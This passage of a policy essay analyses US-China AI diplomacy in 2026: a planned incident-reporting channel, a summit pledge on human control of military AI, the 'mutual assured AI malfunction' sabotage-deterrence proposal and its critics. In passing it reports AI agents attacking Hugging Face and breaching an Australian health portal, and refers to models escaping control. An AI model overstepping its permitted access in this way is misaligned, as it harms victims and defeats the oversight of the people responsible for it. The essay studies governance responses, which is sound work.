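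Prompt reporting also depends on the company knowing what has happened. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, even a government with a perfect channel would have had nothing to report. Victims may need a way to report an attack first and ask the other country whether one of its models is involved.

Chernobyl is a useful precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials acknowledged the accident only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might release dangerous radiation across a border. They could agree on a threshold that quickly because an international nuclear agency already existed and radiation can be measured in standard units, whereas no comparable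 unit exists for an AI agent's behaviour.

The two governments had not yet settled most of the practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not give a starting date, define an incident or say what information the two sides would share. By mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would also not warn other affected governments, such as Australia's. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

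A hotline between governments is also useful only if someone answers it. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, the American ambassador struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who talk every week about small incidents would probably be more reliable than a hotline that officials use only in a crisis.

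### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On its face, this agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

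However, no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military operations. Bessent may have described a real agreement that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or he may have presented a general remark as a specific promise.

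The promise is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole campaign or would have to confirm every strike. The answer could determine whether the rule has any effect. American forces used AI to help generate about 1,000 targets on the first day of their campaign against Iran. One officer checking all of them over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each.

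Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI system's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also thinks researchers have worked out too few concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Such scenarios would give negotiators something specific to discuss in the next round of talks, much as the 1958 experts gave diplomats a list of detectable nuclear tests.

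The leaders in Shenzhen handled nuclear weapons more formally than AI. According to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting and jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their countries also promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same sentence in 1985, so the leaders could repeat words that their governments had long accepted, but no equivalent sentence exists yet for AI.

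UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, no result of it was public.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some American strategists want to reduce the hazards of superintelligence through rivalry instead of diplomacy. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published the best-known proposal, "Superintelligence Strategy", in March 2025. The paper addresses readers who think in terms of deterrence and national survival, and argues that they should fear an uncontrolled race.

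"Superintelligence Strategy" mainly proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that rivals have a reason to stop any country's dash for superintelligence, whether they expect that country to succeed or to lose control of the AI. They could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. The threat of these preventive attacks is meant to deter governments from starting.

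Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already in this situation, but that governments could make it more stable. They suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear which projects would provoke one. They also recommend keeping advanced chips and models from terrorists, and making more drones and chips in America so that the country can compete without rushing to build superintelligence.

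Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the paper appeared. A nuclear attacker expects the other side to retaliate and destroy its cities, but a country whose data centre is sabotaged loses only the project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 10 to the country that builds it. If sabotage would mean a loss of 1, the country should try to build it unless its rivals have at least about a 91% chance of stopping the project. If failure would mean a loss of 100, as it might with nuclear retaliation, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter the attempt. Sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

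Mutual sabotage probably isn't a very reliable way to restrain rival AI projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in 2025 that it probably wouldn't work, partly because a developer can keep copies of its model and move its work elsewhere. Iran replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges destroyed by Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme.

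Governments would also have to notice a dangerous project in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, argued that rivals would need to act on warning signs that appear earlier and are easier to see than AI already improving itself. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. A rival might miss a small project that had found a more efficient method, in which case deterrence would fail. It might also mistake an ordinary commercial model for a bid for dominance, which could start a war.

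Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the strategy later in 2025 as the best option available. They have a point, because each alternative faces the same problems. A treaty would also need reliable ways to detect cheating, and a race to superintelligence might provoke sabotage even if nobody had called it deterrence. Their idea is more useful as a warning to a government planning such a race than as a way to keep the peace. Wang has become more worried about control. VOA reports that he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people.

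### Traps and secrets

American sceptics also suspect China of negotiating in bad faith. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts China's claims that it has little interest in AGI and does not know the risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different course. The newspaper suggests that Chinese negotiators could use their position to win concessions, as many in Washington believe they did when China joined the World Trade Organization.

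That is a good argument against an agreement that gives China chips or technical secrets in return for promises, but a much weaker one against a channel for warnings, since America loses little by learning that a Chinese model has escaped. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He says China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. But he still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

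Others may dismiss the talks as symbolic. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough there. The dialogue runs through the trade negotiators, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now if each country described the risks it sees and what it can do about them at home.

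Critics of securitisation worry that even if officials do come to treat AI hazards as matters of national security, they may classify the evidence that scientists, companies and other countries need. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons so secret that even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, lost access to it. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the White House has not published its framework for testing models and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects as a deterrent would make the secrecy worse, because developers that fear attack have a strong reason to hide their work.

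Governments can reach agreements despite secrecy. In the missile talks that led to the 1972 limits, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation, who were not supposed to know about them. The negotiators still reached an agreement, using figures from American satellites. With AI, governments may have to rely much more on what developers tell them.

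### What rivalry has ruled out

The race framing does not seem to block cooperation altogether. Trump used it far more than Biden did, yet his talks with China produced a regular dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, while Biden's produced one sentence about nuclear weapons. Mythos and the failures of control that followed seem to have mattered more than either president's language. Biden's officials had raised runaway AI before there was a case that could make it seem less abstract in Beijing.

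The race framing seems to limit what the two governments will discuss. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding by saying it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has accepted talks with China but cites China as his reason for refusing a slowdown. The framing is only part of the obstacle to a joint slowdown, though, because distrust and weak verification would make one difficult even if both governments feared AI more than they feared each other.

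In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the US-China AI dialogue should cover next, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Common requirements would delay companies in both countries somewhat, and testers could check at least part of the work. If Washington and Beijing agreed to them, they would accept a small loss of speed for the sake of safety, which neither has yet done in these talks.
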